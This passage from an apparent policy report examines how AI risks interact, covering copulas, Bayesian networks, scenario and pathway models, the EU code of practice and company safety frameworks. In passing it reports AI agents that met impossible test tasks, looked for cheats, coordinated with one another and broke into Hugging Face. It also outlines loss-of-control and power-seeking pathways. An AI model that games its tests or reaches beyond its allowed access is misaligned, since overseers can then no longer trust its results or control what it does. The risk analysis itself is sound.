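Leaving out arrows between risks keeps the number of probabilities manageable. A full description of how 24 risks could occur together takes almost 17 million probabilities, but 192 are enough if each risk has at most three direct causes.

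Feedback is harder to include, because the arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop. Analysts can represent it by giving each year its own set of points, so that attacks in 2027 affect power in 2028, which affects attacks in 2029. This multiplies the number of points, and analysts have to estimate how quickly each effect works.

### Dependence without arrows

Analysts can describe how strongly two risks tend to occur together even when they can't agree on the causes. One way is to use a *copula*, a function that combines the risks' separate probabilities into a joint probability, given an assumption about how the risks depend on each other. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* suggests using copulas for correlated failures, such as several AI agents failing at once.

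The most familiar copula, the Gaussian, treats each risk as having a hidden danger score drawn from a bell curve. A weapons catastrophe happens when its score is in the worst 21%, and a power catastrophe when its score is in the worst 18%. The analyst chooses the correlation between the two scores. A correlation of 0 makes the risks independent, with a joint probability of 3.8%, while a correlation of 0.4 raises the joint probability to 7.3%, the same as in the race between developers.

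A copula is useful when analysts need only the total, as an insurer might. It doesn't help them choose a remedy, because it doesn't represent causes. Analysts also have to estimate the correlation. If experts could only place it between 0.2 and 0.6, the joint probability could range from 5.4% to 9.5%.

The type of copula matters too, especially for extreme events. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks valued bundles of loans with the Gaussian copula, which assumes that the most extreme outcomes rarely coincide unless the correlation is very high. Other types allow extreme outcomes to coincide more often. Choosing between types requires records of past extremes, and there are none for AI catastrophes.

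### Missing links and unmeasured weights

All these methods can go wrong if a link is missing. In a contagion model, distress can't travel along a missing link, so the model will underestimate the distress if its other numbers are right. In a Bayesian network, leaving out an arrow amounts to claiming that one thing has no direct effect on another, even if the analyst left it out to be cautious.

Some links don't exist until somebody creates them, so a list of suppliers would not have helped anyone predict that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face. Cen and colleagues found 35 documents about the incident, so their dataset records the link very well, but only after the event.

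Not knowing how strong the links are is an even bigger problem. In the DebtRank example, the hospital ends up worse off than the bank only if its exposure to the software company is above about 0.38. If we knew only that this exposure lay between 0.1 and 0.9, the hospital's final distress could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.46, and we couldn't tell whether the hospital or the bank needed help first.

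The common-cause example is just as sensitive. Suppose the race raised the chance of a weapons catastrophe only from 15% to 35%, and of a power catastrophe only from 12% to 32%. The overall chances would still be 21% and 18%, but the chance of both happening would fall from 7.3% to 4.6%.

Finance has much better data for these methods than AI does. A bank knows how much it has lent and to whom, and supervisors require it to report its largest exposures. But these records did not show important links in 2008, when banks that had never lent to one another lost money together because they held similar assets. For AI, comparable records mostly don't exist. A hospital may not know which model its software supplier uses, let alone which cloud company runs the model. Cen and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this limited view an "accountability horizon".

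*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* proposes dealing with the shortage of data by sampling from ranges of estimates, much as the German energy study did, and updating them as evidence arrives. But the paper warns that poor inputs will give poor outputs. It also notes that attackers learn from failure, so their hundredth attempt will differ from their first. A link measured last year may therefore be stronger now.

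Researchers could measure some of the missing exposures by studying what happened when Anthropic switched off two of its models in June 2026. With records of how much work each customer lost and how quickly that customer moved to another provider, they could measure how much each one depended on Anthropic.

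## Scenarios and step-by-step pathways to harm

Dependency maps and Bayesian networks show what could affect what, but they usually leave out how quickly events follow one another and how people react. A *scenario*, a description of how events might unfold, can include both.

A list with separate entries for model theft and biological weapons leaves out the order and timing of events and how people respond to them. Suppose someone steals an AI model that is good at biology. The copy is much less dangerous if the developer had already removed the most hazardous knowledge from the model. The developer might interrupt the copying if they notice the break-in within an hour, but not if they notice a month later. The government may then restrict similar models, and the thief may sell the copy before the police find it.

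Analysts use *exploratory scenarios* to describe what could happen under a set of conditions, such as fast progress and weak regulation. They use *pathway models* to trace the steps from one hazard to one harm, sometimes with a probability at each step. Exploratory scenarios can combine many risks but are often vague about causes, while pathway models are more exact about causes but can easily stay within one risk category.

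### Futures built from a survey

In 2022, Kilian and colleagues used a survey to build the four clusters of possible futures that Koessler and Schuett later cited as an example of cross-impact analysis. Kilian's team described the future of AI with 14 dimensions, such as how quickly AI improves, who develops it and how strong international governance is. Each dimension had three or four possible conditions, 47 in all by their count. Choosing one condition from each dimension gives 15,116,544 possible futures.

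The evidence came from 79 people who rated how likely each condition was and 42 who rated its impact. They ranged from people with basic knowledge of AI safety to specialists in the field. Kilian and colleagues averaged the ratings for pairs of conditions, kept 1,120 pairs, sorted them into four groups with a clustering algorithm, and wrote a story for each group.

The stories combine risks from different categories. In Emergence, the story with the greatest impact, a non-Western state makes a sudden leap in AI capability during an arms race. A few companies or secret government programmes control the technology, and the main dangers are system failures and AI that seeks power. The MIT taxonomy would put the race, the concentrated control and the power-seeking in three different subdomains.

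But the numbers behind the stories don't capture interactions. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to judge each condition independently, then gave each pair the average of its two scores. For example, artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) had a likelihood of 0.51, and a competitive race to develop it had 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. But the probability of both can't be above 0.51, the lower of the two. The individual ratings weren't consistent probabilities either, since three alternative dates for the arrival of advanced AI scored 42%, 66% and 43%, which add up to 151%. The study is a good source of combinations to think about, but it doesn't estimate how one condition changes another.

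Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, wrote more specific scenarios based on recent research about systems of AI agents. In one, agents trade and manage electricity on a smart grid. Some trading agents move as a herd and make prices volatile, and some agents collude without any explicit agreement. The other scenario is about social welfare, where a form of social scoring emerges from the way agents interact. These are mainly interactions between systems, but they could also connect risks, for instance if erratic trading contributed to a blackout. Darius and colleagues then sorted the risks they had found into a taxonomy, so scenarios can also supply a taxonomy's entries.

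### From one hazard to one harm

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) presents pathway models for six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For each risk, Chin identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence, and uses a flowchart to show the steps of one example. In the biological example, a malicious actor uses an AI design tool to design, produce and release a dangerous agent.

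Chin took the steps from published work and added a historical parallel for each risk, such as the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States. The evidence is weakest for sudden loss of control, where the flowchart follows a work of fiction.

The format helps planners see where a safeguard could go. In the biological example, they could limit the tool's capabilities at the start or reduce the severity of a pandemic at the end. Gradual loss of control offers fewer chances to intervene early, because the hazard is AI that is useful for many kinds of work, and most people want such AI.

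Chin analyses each risk independently and assigns no probabilities, but some of the pathways' flowcharts could be joined into a small network. One consequence of a cyberattack is more international conflict, and the geopolitical pathway starts from an unstable international environment. In the loss-of-control pathway, an AI system creates biological weapons, which the biological pathway attributes to human attackers. Chin comes close to joining the pathways in a closing example, where an AI race leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. Chin gives power concentration no pathway of its own and only briefly mentions surveillance by authoritarian regimes.

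*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) gives more attention to what happens after something has gone wrong. Its main pathway has these steps:

1. A hazardous process involving AI has serious effects in the real world.
2. The effects spread widely.
3. Attempts to intervene fail.
4. The result is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation.
5. Efforts to preserve or rebuild what matters fail, and the loss becomes permanent.

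A local failure can spread if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. Kolt and colleagues describe a cascade of power cuts and lost connections. If a faulty AI system set off a similar cascade, the outcome would depend on backup power and on whether repair crews had another way to communicate.

The paper requires separate evidence for each step, so evidence that AI could cause a blackout doesn't establish that nobody could restore the power. This requirement is the most useful part of the analysis. The analysis rests on conceptual argument and published research, and gives no numerical estimates.

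This pathway crosses risk categories more than Chin's models do. Misaligned AI, human misuse, careless organisations and competition can each start the process or contribute to it later. For example, competition might weaken the safeguards needed to stop an accident from spreading.

The paper also separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of avoiding permanent loss once it has happened. If, to use invented figures, the first is 10% and the second is 95%, the chance of permanent loss through a catastrophe is 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05). The total chance of permanent loss also includes the chance that it happens *without* a catastrophe. For example, people might gradually hand important decisions to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back. Scenarios only about dramatic events would leave this out.

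### Categories that overlap on purpose

Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate how likely a chain of failures is and how much damage it would do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* turns the method into a spreadsheet workbook for assessing AI systems.

The workbook has a taxonomy with four main categories: what the system can do, what dangerous subjects it knows about, what tools and access it has, and which parts of life it could harm. The categories overlap on purpose. A possible attack on a power grid might come up under the system's planning ability, its knowledge of cybersecurity, its internet access and the infrastructure at risk. An assessor who missed it under one heading would have three more chances to notice it. The overlap also creates duplicate entries, so counting entries by category would be even less informative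 than it is in the MIT repository.

Assessors build pathways in both directions. They start from a capability and ask what harm it could lead to, then start from a harm and ask what would have made it possible. To help with the steps in between, the workbook offers 26 *propagation operators*, which describe ways for harm to spread or change. They include:

- *accumulation*: small harms add up to a large one
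- *correlation*: many copies of a system make related decisions, with bad effects that tests of a single copy would miss
- *compounding*: a harm appears only when something else also goes wrong
- *external opacity*: outsiders can't see how people are using the system, so they can't step in

One example begins with careless developers using AI to write code. Automated scripts exploit weaknesses in the code, and the same weaknesses appear across critical infrastructure. Because the police and other outsiders can't see what is happening, criminals can coordinate their attacks, and the economy suffers. The operators prompt assessors to think of such sequences, but unlike the contagion formulas used for banks, they don't calculate how much harm passes from one step to the next.

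More thorough versions of the assessment also include a grid for interactions. Assessors consider how each aspect of the system might combine with each of the others, much as in a cross-impact matrix. They rate every scenario on a six-level severity scale and a nine-level likelihood scale.

They base the likelihood on tests where possible. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that figure is partial evidence for one step of a misuse pathway. For many steps, they have only expert judgement. When the paper came out in 2025, the workbook was in early user testing, and its developers had not yet published full case studies.

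The summary at the end can still hide how pathways add up, because it reports the highest risk level among the scenarios, not their total. Suppose ten independent pathways each have a 5% chance of causing the same severe harm. The summary would reflect a 5% chance, but the chance that at least one pathway causes the harm is about 40%. The paper acknowledges that analysts often study pathways one at a time, and it recommends network models to combine them.

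### One scenario through the three example risks

The following scenario is invented, and the evidence is much stronger for some of its links than for others. It shows where separate assessments of cyber capability, biosecurity and power concentration would probably stop following the chain of events.

| Month | What happens | Interaction | Where a separate assessment stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Hackers use AI tools to copy a restricted model that is strong in biology | None yet | The cyber team repairs the security hole and closes the case |
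| March | The government limits all similar models to a few approved organisations | Offsetting: misuse becomes harder, but control becomes more concentrated | The biosecurity team records a new safeguard, but not who gains power from it |
| June | University laboratories lose access, and their work on tests and treatments slows down | Worsening: any outbreak would now do more damage | The team studying power concentration records less competition, but not slower medical research |
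| October | A group with the stolen copy releases a pathogen, which spreads widely because tests arrive late | Enabling: the theft made the attack possible | The biosecurity team had tested the developer's own version, which refuses dangerous requests |
| December | The government extends the restrictions with no end date | Feedback: concentrated control worsened the outbreak, which now prolongs that control | All three teams treat this as a political decision outside their work |

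Each team could do its own job well and still miss most of how the harm came about. The January theft contributes to the October outbreak by giving the attackers a model and by provoking restrictions that slow medical research, but the cyber team's file would include neither effect.

The government's response is also reasonable in isolation, since officials would want to protect other dangerous models after one was stolen. The restriction causes trouble because it applies to the laboratories that were preparing for an outbreak, and because of its timing. If those laboratories had finished their tests before March, losing access in June would have mattered much less.

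A thorough cyber team might trace the consequences of the model's theft beyond cybersecurity. But to foresee the later steps, the team would need to know about medical research and government policy, and someone would have to give it time to investigate them.

### Why a detailed story seems too likely

Suppose each of the five steps has a 70% chance of happening, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the story so far falls with every step:

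| After step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the story so far | 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% | 17% |

So the whole story is unlikely even if each step is likely. And 70% is far too high for some of these steps. If the theft has a 10% chance, the attack a 2% chance and the other three steps a 70% chance each, the chance of the whole story is about 0.07%, or roughly 1 in 1,500.

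Extra detail can only make a story less probable, but it often makes people think the story is more probable. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations completely in the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the break would follow. The second group gave higher probabilities, although every future with both events is also a future with the break. The invasion provided a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. The scenario in the table could have the same effect, since each month's events seem to explain the next month's.

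Small errors in the estimated chance of each step also compound when analysts multiply the estimates. If the true chance of each step in a five-step scenario could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, the chance of the whole scenario could be from 3% to 59%.

Vivid scenarios can also draw attention away from dull ones. A stolen model and a deliberate epidemic are easier to remember than hundreds of local councils that each rely a little more on the same software every year. Kilian and colleagues warn that people tend to judge recent events as more likely, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* warns that assessors may stick too closely to the examples they are given. In the 2022 survey, respondents with only basic knowledge gave more extreme and more scattered ratings than specialists. Kilian and colleagues suggest that extreme answers may appeal more to people new to the subject. If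 so, who writes the scenarios could affect which dangers a company prepares for.

A handful of scenarios is also not a representative sample of possible futures. Kilian and colleagues chose how many clusters their algorithm should produce, and one of the four resulting scenarios is disastrous. This doesn't mean that disaster has a 25% chance, because they could have asked for ten clusters and found one or three disastrous scenarios.

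### Many stories, branch points and weak safeguards

One reply to these objections is to write many more scenarios. The 17% in the example is the chance of one story, and other stories could lead to the same outcome. If ten stories each had a 2% chance and no two could both happen, the chance of the outcome would be 20%. A planner with a single vivid story could therefore overestimate how likely that story is and still underestimate the overall danger.

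A computer can produce thousands of scenarios, as in the German energy study, and analysts can discard the inconsistent ones with the checks used in cross-impact balance. This gives dull scenarios a fairer chance of being included. But the share of scenarios that end badly still depends on the program's assumptions.

Another reply is to mark the points where a story could have gone differently. The worked scenario has at least three:

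- *Does the developer notice the theft before the copying finishes?* If so, this story ends in January.
- *Do the restrictions exempt medical research?* An exemption wouldn't prevent the attack, but tests would arrive sooner and the outbreak would do less damage.
- *Do the restrictions have a fixed end date?* An end date would do nothing about the outbreak, but it would make it harder for the approved organisations to keep their advantage indefinitely.

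Three yes-or-no questions turn one scenario into eight versions, although some end early. These branch points make the ending seem less inevitable and give critics something specific to dispute. They also show that a remedy for one risk may not reduce another.

The best defence of scenarios is that people can use them to find weak safeguards without knowing how likely each scenario is. Halving the chance of any one step halves the chance of the whole scenario, whatever the other probabilities are. In the example, it would fall from 17% to about 8%. Planners can therefore choose among safeguards by comparing how much each one costs and how many other scenarios contain the step it addresses. Theft of a model could appear in scenarios about fraud, espionage, attacks on infrastructure and AI that escapes control, so protecting models better would help with all of them.

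However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that blocking one pathway leaves the alternatives open. If developers made their models impossible to steal, attackers could still use biological tools that are free to download, so the overall chance of an attack would fall by less than the chance of this particular scenario.

The probabilistic workbook goes further and keeps the probabilities, though only in broad bands. It argues that a rough estimate with written reasoning is a better basis for decisions than an unexamined intuition, and that even a very unlikely event deserves attention if it could be catastrophic. This is convincing for short pathways where test results support most of the steps, but less so for a story like the one above, where the highest plausible estimate was about 19 times the lowest. For such stories, a company would do better to act on the weak points it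 finds and leave the final percentage out of its decisions.

It is also unclear whether scenarios help people find weak points, and neither Chin nor Kilian and colleagues tested this. A simple experiment would give several teams only the facts available before a little-known AI incident. Half the teams would work from a list of risk categories and half would write scenarios. The researchers would then count how many teams in each group identified the safeguard that failed.

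## Whether company and government risk assessments should change

Assessing interactions takes time that a safety team could spend on other work, so it is worth doing only if it would change decisions. Sometimes it wouldn't. For example, a model that clearly helps novices make biological weapons needs safeguards whatever its effect on other risks.

Decisions about security spending are more likely to change. Suppose better protection against model theft costs 8 units and prevents 5 units of harm from cyberattacks and 6 from biological weapons. A cyber team and a biosecurity team would each reject the project if they counted only their own risk. But the total benefit is 11 units, so the company should pay for it.

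Decisions about releases and repairs could change too. Officials who had to consider power concentration might still restrict a dangerous model, but set an end date or exempt medical researchers. After the break-in at Hugging Face, engineers who knew the order of events would fix the impossible test tasks as well as the network defences.

### What the EU code requires

In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to comply with the AI Act. The rules on severe risks are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign it agree to follow these steps before they put a model on the market:

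1. List the systemic risks from the model. The list must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.
2. Analyse each risk on the list, by writing scenarios, testing the model and estimating the probability and severity of harm.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
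4. If they aren't, add safeguards and start again from step 1.

Step 3 of the code does require a combined judgement. Under Measure 4.1, a company must determine whether "each identified systemic risk" and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, and justify its method. But the code doesn't explain how to get from the separate risks to the overall one, and its glossary doesn't define "overall systemic risk". A company could argue that the overall risk is acceptable because each separate risk is.

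That argument can fail even when the risks don't affect one another. If a company accepted a 2% chance of catastrophe from each of the four required risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

Interactions also come up in step 1. An appendix lists features that help companies recognise a systemic risk, including that it "can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions". A company might therefore list cyberattacks partly because they could trigger other risks, but step 2 doesn't explicitly require it to estimate how likely that is.

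The European Commission also names power concentration among the examples that companies must draw on when they compile their lists of risks. But it isn't one of the four required risks, so a company can consider it and leave it out.

Step 4 is a good opportunity to catch offsetting, because the company lists the model's risks again after it adds a safeguard. The code counts "release and distribution strategies" as a possible source of risk, so a company could include the power it gains by restricting access to a model. But the code doesn't specifically require companies to look for risks that their own safeguards create.

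*AI Agents Under EU Law* objects that the EU's list of four harms leaves out cascades between AI agents. The list does omit them, although the code's appendix on sources of risk mentions collusion and other interactions between AI systems. Deciding who must act is harder. The code applies only to a model's developer, and another company that builds an agent on that model has its own, separate legal duties. If a failure passes between agents from several companies, each company may reasonably regard most of the chain as someone else's responsibility.

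The paper's advice to agent providers would help a little. It recommends that they start with a full inventory of what the agent can do, where its data goes and which systems it connects to. With these inventories, investigators could at least work out where a failure might spread.

### What the companies require of themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also have their own frameworks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* came out in May 2026, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April.

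| Source | Main categories | Provision on combined risk |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and any others the company identifies | "The overall systemic risk" must be acceptable |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | "We will provide an overall risk assessment" |
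| OpenAI | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | None found |
| Google | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine learning research and misalignment | None found in the steps for accepting risk |

Anthropic's provision applies to its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report must analyse the threats separately before it gives the overall assessment. Anthropic promises to explain how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together, but the policy doesn't give a method for combining the threats in that assessment. A new model can also come out between reports. If it is significantly more capable than earlier models, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its risks, but the policy doesn't explicitly require that analysis to include an overall assessment.

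Anthropic and Google both recognise one interaction in their category definitions. Anthropic warns that AI able to automate AI research could make "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly". Google calls the same ability a "substantial cross-cutting risk factor". In both frameworks, this level of capability triggers stricter precautions, so a company can act on an interaction without measuring it.

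Anthropic also addresses power concentration at this level, though only as a recommendation for the whole industry. It suggests that developers will probably need internal controls to stop even their chief executives from misusing the most capable models.

Google's approach can miss risks that span two categories. If a model reaches none of the specified capability levels, Google deems its risk acceptable. Suppose a model's ability in hacking falls just short of the cyber level and its ability in biology falls just short of the CBRN level. An attacker might use it to break into a laboratory's network and then interpret the stolen data, but neither test would necessarily measure how much the model helped with the whole plan.

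OpenAI decides whether to accept the remaining risk by reviewing the tiers "for each systemic risk category". Its public framework summarises a document that OpenAI prepares under the EU code, so the full version may explain how the company judges overall risk. OpenAI's definition of severe harm could also make interactions harder to notice. The definition includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from "a single incident", but a theft in January and an outbreak in October might count as two incidents even if the theft led to the outbreak.

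### Risks that nobody has to assess

A combined assessment can't include a risk that nobody examines. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's older framework with the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. OpenAI (2026) says that framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

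Coggins and colleagues found that the framework calls for evaluation of at least some risks in three subdomains: weapons and cyberattacks, governance failure, and dangerous capabilities. It calls for research, but not systematic evaluation, in three more: competitive dynamics, AI that pursues its own goals, and lack of robustness. It calls for neither in the other 18, which include power centralization and multi-agent risks. The multi-agent subdomain is the one that best describes how OpenAI's agents cooperated before they attacked Hugging Face.

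The gap is even larger for interactions. The three evaluated subdomains form only 3 of the taxonomy's 276 pairs of subdomains, or about 1%. Adding the three research subdomains brings the total to 15 pairs, or about 5%.

The framework covers only severe harm and is one of several safety policies, so OpenAI may address the other 18 subdomains elsewhere. Coggins and colleagues mention that AI risks interact, but they didn't study how OpenAI handles those interactions.

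OpenAI's criteria for choosing priorities explain part of the result. It favours risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Gradual shifts of power and most interactions between risks are hard to measure. The criteria are sensible for choosing which tests to run first, but a company that used them to decide which risks to think about would miss many.

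OpenAI isn't alone in lacking good methods. In their April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to account for "complex interactions, non-linear dynamics and unknown risks" when identifying where AI risks come from. They classify it as a challenge to traditional risk management, so companies can't solve it just by applying existing standards more carefully. They also find little guidance on how to use the results of model tests in a broader model of risk.

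The EU code requires companies that sign it to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods of risk modelling, but nobody has shown that the state-of-the-art methods for modelling interactions are accurate. A regulator who demanded a combined model could receive an impressive document with very little evidence behind it.

### Five possible reforms

The proposals in this table range from a small database change to a new step before a major release. The costs are rough estimates.

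| Reform | Cost | What it would catch | Who would own the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several labels per record | Low, since software already assigns labels | Incidents that span categories, but not what led to what | The people who maintain the database |
| Typed links between records | Moderate, because someone has to judge each link | The order of events and the kind of interaction | Incident investigators |
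| Conditional questions in expert surveys | About two hours per expert for ten pairs of risks | The size of joint probabilities, including for events that haven't happened | The survey team, though nobody has to act on the answers |
| A check on whether each safeguard raises another risk | Hours or days per release | Offsetting | Whoever proposes the safeguard |
| One combined assessment before a major release | From a day's meeting to months of modelling | Possibly all five kinds of interaction | A named executive |

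Several labels would make incidents that span categories easier to find, but they wouldn't show which risk acted on which.

*Typed links between records*

A *risk ontology* can fill that gap. It is a formal vocabulary, searchable by computer, that defines kinds of things, such as hazards and consequences, and the relations between them. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) present one called AIRO, and a companion vocabulary of AI risks, in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*. They have merged both into the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a shared resource that already covered data protection.

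An investigator could record the Hugging Face incident as a chain, using links such as "led to" and "worsened". Impossible tasks led to a search for cheats, which led to contact between agents, which worsened the attack. A researcher could then look up every incident in which contact between agents worsened a cyberattack.

MIT's taxonomy isn't ready for this. Golpayegani and colleagues note that it is available as spreadsheets but not in the kind of machine-readable format ontologies use. Their own ontology, AIRO, would also need some adaptation. They designed it for AI systems and left out general-purpose models because the AI Act has a different risk process for those models.

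The amount of work depends on what people try to link. If adding links took half an hour per incident, the 1,600 incidents in the MIT tracker would take 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The repository's 1,725 risks form almost 1.5 million pairs, so its maintainers could realistically record only the links that the source documents already describe.

*Conditional questions in expert surveys*

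Unlike incident records, conditional questions cover events that haven't happened yet. But a company could read the answers and change nothing, so this reform would help researchers and governments more directly than it would affect release decisions.

*Checking safeguards for side effects*

Some of the groundwork for a safeguard check already exists. The MIT team has a database of more than 2,200 measures for reducing AI risk, each coded by the risk it addresses. A company can use it to compare the measures for cyberattacks, for example, with those for another risk. A measure on both lists deserves extra protection, because its failure could raise both risks at once.

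However, knowing which risk a measure reduces isn't enough to know which risks it raises. Checking 2,200 measures against the other 23 subdomains would take more than 50,000 judgements, but a company needs to check only the safeguards it plans to use. Ten safeguards would take 230 judgements, or about 38 hours at ten minutes each, and most of the answers would be obvious.

For each safeguard that could raise another risk, the company would write down who might suffer, how it will find out if they do, and when it will review the decision. Anthropic's restrictions on its Mythos models would have been a good test of this check. Anthropic would have had to write down who gained control and for how long, though this wouldn't have shown that the restrictions were wrong.

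*One combined assessment before a major release*

The simplest way to look for interactions between risks is to hold a meeting. The people responsible for each risk read one another's scenarios in advance and look for places where one scenario supplies a missing step in another. A more elaborate option is for a company to build a cross-impact matrix or a Bayesian network. The meeting would probably find most of the important links that the staff already know about, while the model would be more useful for working out their combined effect. Since the estimates for most links are poor, companies should begin with the meeting.

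### What governments can add

No company can assess the total risk from the industry. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers increasingly judge a new model by how much risk it adds to some baseline, such as a rival's model or their own previous one. They note that each new model may add very little risk while the total keeps rising.

Even without that effect, small risks at separate companies can add up, and a security flaw in software they all use could make several of them fail at once.

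The EU's AI Office is well placed to look for such patterns, because every company that signs the code must send it a report on each model. The experts who led the drafting expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties, so comparing the reports should be feasible. But the same experts warned in July 2025 that the office had too few staff and that it was "nobody's job" to study the frontier. They recommended creating a unit to do this and having 100 people on the office's AI safety team. Without these additions, the office might never combine the information it needs, even if it collects it all.

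Governments should also check their own measures for side effects. The US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models was a safeguard, but it also gave officials new power over who could use AI. The officials who issue such an order should record that effect, and an independent body should review their account.

### How combined assessments could make things worse

An advantage of separate limits is that outsiders can check them. Under the EU code, companies must define measurable tiers for each of the four required risks, so outsiders can fairly easily ask whether a model has reached one. In a combined assessment, a company could argue that its excellent cyber defences make up for weak biological safeguards, or that the benefits of release outweigh both risks.

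Anthropic's policy has already moved from fixed levels towards broader written arguments about whether a model is safe, though it still has thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version attached required safeguards to each capability level. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

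Anthropic said it made this change because less careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused alone. Combined assessment didn't cause the change, but the example still supports the objection, because outsiders can judge more easily whether a company kept a promise to pause than whether it made a reasonable argument.

Combined assessments can also delay action. Suppose early tests show that a model can help novices make a weapon. If the company waited three months for a study of how that risk affects other risks, the obvious danger would remain in the meantime.

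Finally, when several teams share a risk, it may end up with no one responsible for it. After a theft that led to an outbreak, the cyber team could say it had no expertise in biology, and the biosecurity team could say it wasn't in charge of security. On paper, Anthropic avoids this problem by leaving the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy.

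A named decision-maker can still make a bad decision. Coggins and colleagues point out that OpenAI's chief executive can reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, subject to oversight by a board committee. Executives who benefit from a release may be too willing to believe that the risks offset one another. Anthropic requires outside review only in some cases, mainly when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

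### Which reforms survive

These objections are weak against giving risks several labels, adding typed links between them and asking conditional questions. These changes add information without changing any limit, and a company can act on a clear danger while researchers collect that information. The objections are also weak against the safeguard check, because it is quick and the person who proposes the safeguard is responsible for the answer. The check should come first, since there is better evidence that restrictions shift control than there is for most other interactions.

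A combined assessment is defensible if it can tighten the limits on a single risk but never loosen them. A model that failed its biological test would then stay restricted however well it did on the others, and one that passed every test could still be delayed if two of its abilities were dangerous together. The company could act on a failed test immediately, without waiting for the combined assessment, but would have to finish that assessment before releasing the model.

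A drawback of this rule is that the company couldn't use the combined assessment to drop a safeguard, even if the safeguard did more harm by increasing another risk than it prevented. The company could still reduce that harm, for example by setting an end date for the safeguard. If that wasn't enough, it would have to change the limit and defend the change in public.

A single score for total risk would be unreliable, because it would depend on links between risks that nobody can yet measure, and a company could adjust its assumptions until the score was acceptable. A short signed statement would be more useful. It would list the interactions the company considered, the evidence for each, what the company changed as a result, and which interactions it set aside. If one of those set aside later caused harm, investigators would know who had dismissed it and why.

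Companies could start without new laws. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of its framework since May 2024, so either company could add these steps to its next version. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. At the first review, the European Commission could define "overall systemic risk" and require companies to name the interactions behind their judgement.
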